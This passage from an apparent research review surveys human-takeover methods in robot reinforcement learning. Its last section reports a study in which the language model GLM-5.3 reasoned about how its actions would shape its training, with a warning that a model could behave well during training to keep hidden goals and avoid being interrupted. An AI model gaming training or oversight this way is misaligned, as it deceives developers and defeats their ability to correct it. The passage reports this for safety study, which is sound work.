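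On five tasks with a real robot arm, average success was 82.5%, compared with 58.0% for HIL-SERL, an established method that learns from demonstrations and takeovers. People controlled 32.3% of the steps during training, down from 47.1% with HIL-SERL. One assembly task, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%, accounted for more than two fifths of the improvement in average success. However, the correction subtracts nothing if the software already rates the person's action at least as highly as the robot's, even if the rescue has inflated the value of everything that came before.

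In *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the software lowers the values of up to ten robot actions just before each human takeover, relative to an action learned from successful human control. It doesn't try to locate the faulty stretch of actions. People can also mark a situation as beyond rescue, and the software then gives it the same value as never finishing the task. The method reached 90% success on each of five tasks after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. But the robot acts ten times a second, so ten actions cover only the last second before the takeover. If a person takes longer than that to step in, the original mistake won't be among the actions whose values are lowered.

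People who supervise an agent may well step in late. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Participants tended to take over after progress had stalled, and a single poor action did not predict a takeover well. Their corrections were worse than both their own demonstrations and the actions of a well-trained robot. A robot trained to copy every correction would therefore learn some mediocre actions, and penalizing only its last action before a takeover would often target the wrong one.

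Teegavarapu and colleagues treat corrections as suggestions worth exploring, and give the robot a bonus for actions taken under human control. If the robot used a single set of values, the mistake that led the person to take over would be credited with most of the bonus, and the robot would learn to make such mistakes. Their method keeps two sets. One includes the bonus and guides the robot's choices. The other contains only the task reward and is used for all estimates of future reward, so the bonus can't spread back to the mistake. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus loses its influence. The method achieved 10–50% higher success than the methods it was compared with.

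Rescues remain useful data despite these problems. *ROVE* (2026) compares two sets of value estimates for a humanoid robot wiping a whiteboard. Estimates trained without videos of human experience were too high when the robot had erased only part of the writing. Those trained with the videos, which include recoveries from near-failure, tracked the robot's actual progress more closely. The published comparison uses one recorded attempt, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure its size.

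Other software can also make most of the corrections that a person would otherwise make. In Lin and colleagues' system, a scheduling program chooses among the learning robot, a controller that steers it back to a demonstrated path, and a program of prepared movements. Averaged over five tasks, the system had a human intervention rate of 0.77% and a success rate of 89.67%, compared with 54.03% and 83.67% for HIL-SERL. The system periodically withholds the automatic help to test what the robot can do alone. A hospital could similarly test a dosing agent in a simulator without doctors' corrections.

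The scheduler can't decide whether a person may take over, which is a sensible safeguard. However, the low intervention rate measures labour saved, and the experiments weren't designed to test whether a person who rarely has to act would still catch a case that the automatic helpers can't handle.

These robots move plugs, rings and towels, which researchers can put back before trying again. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't repair a damaged object. Nor does it undo harm to a patient, so a hospital that wants a dosing agent to learn from doctors' overrides should retrain it offline and have the new version approved again.

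### Agents that reason about their own training

All the agents discussed so far change their response to overrides through repeated experience. A language model may be able to reason about its training directly. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reported that, in tests that never mentioned training, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, unprompted, that its outputs might be used to train future models, and took this into account when choosing how to act. For example, it sometimes reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later.

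Højmark and Newman, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, call this "update-aware reasoning". In their examples, the model seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals, and pursue them after release. The evolution strategies in Langlois and Everitt's simulator test arrived at a similar pattern by trial and error, but a model that can reason about training might get there without it.

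The finding exposes a gap in the idea of safe interruptibility, though it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 resists being overridden. Safe interruptibility concerns how a learning rule treats the interruptions it records, but a model that anticipates the update could change its behaviour so that people never interrupt it, leaving no interruptions for the rule to ignore. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of the model's habit, during reinforcement learning, of thinking about how it would be rewarded. They urge developers to look for it throughout training, because by the time they check the finished model, the reasoning may already have affected what it learned.
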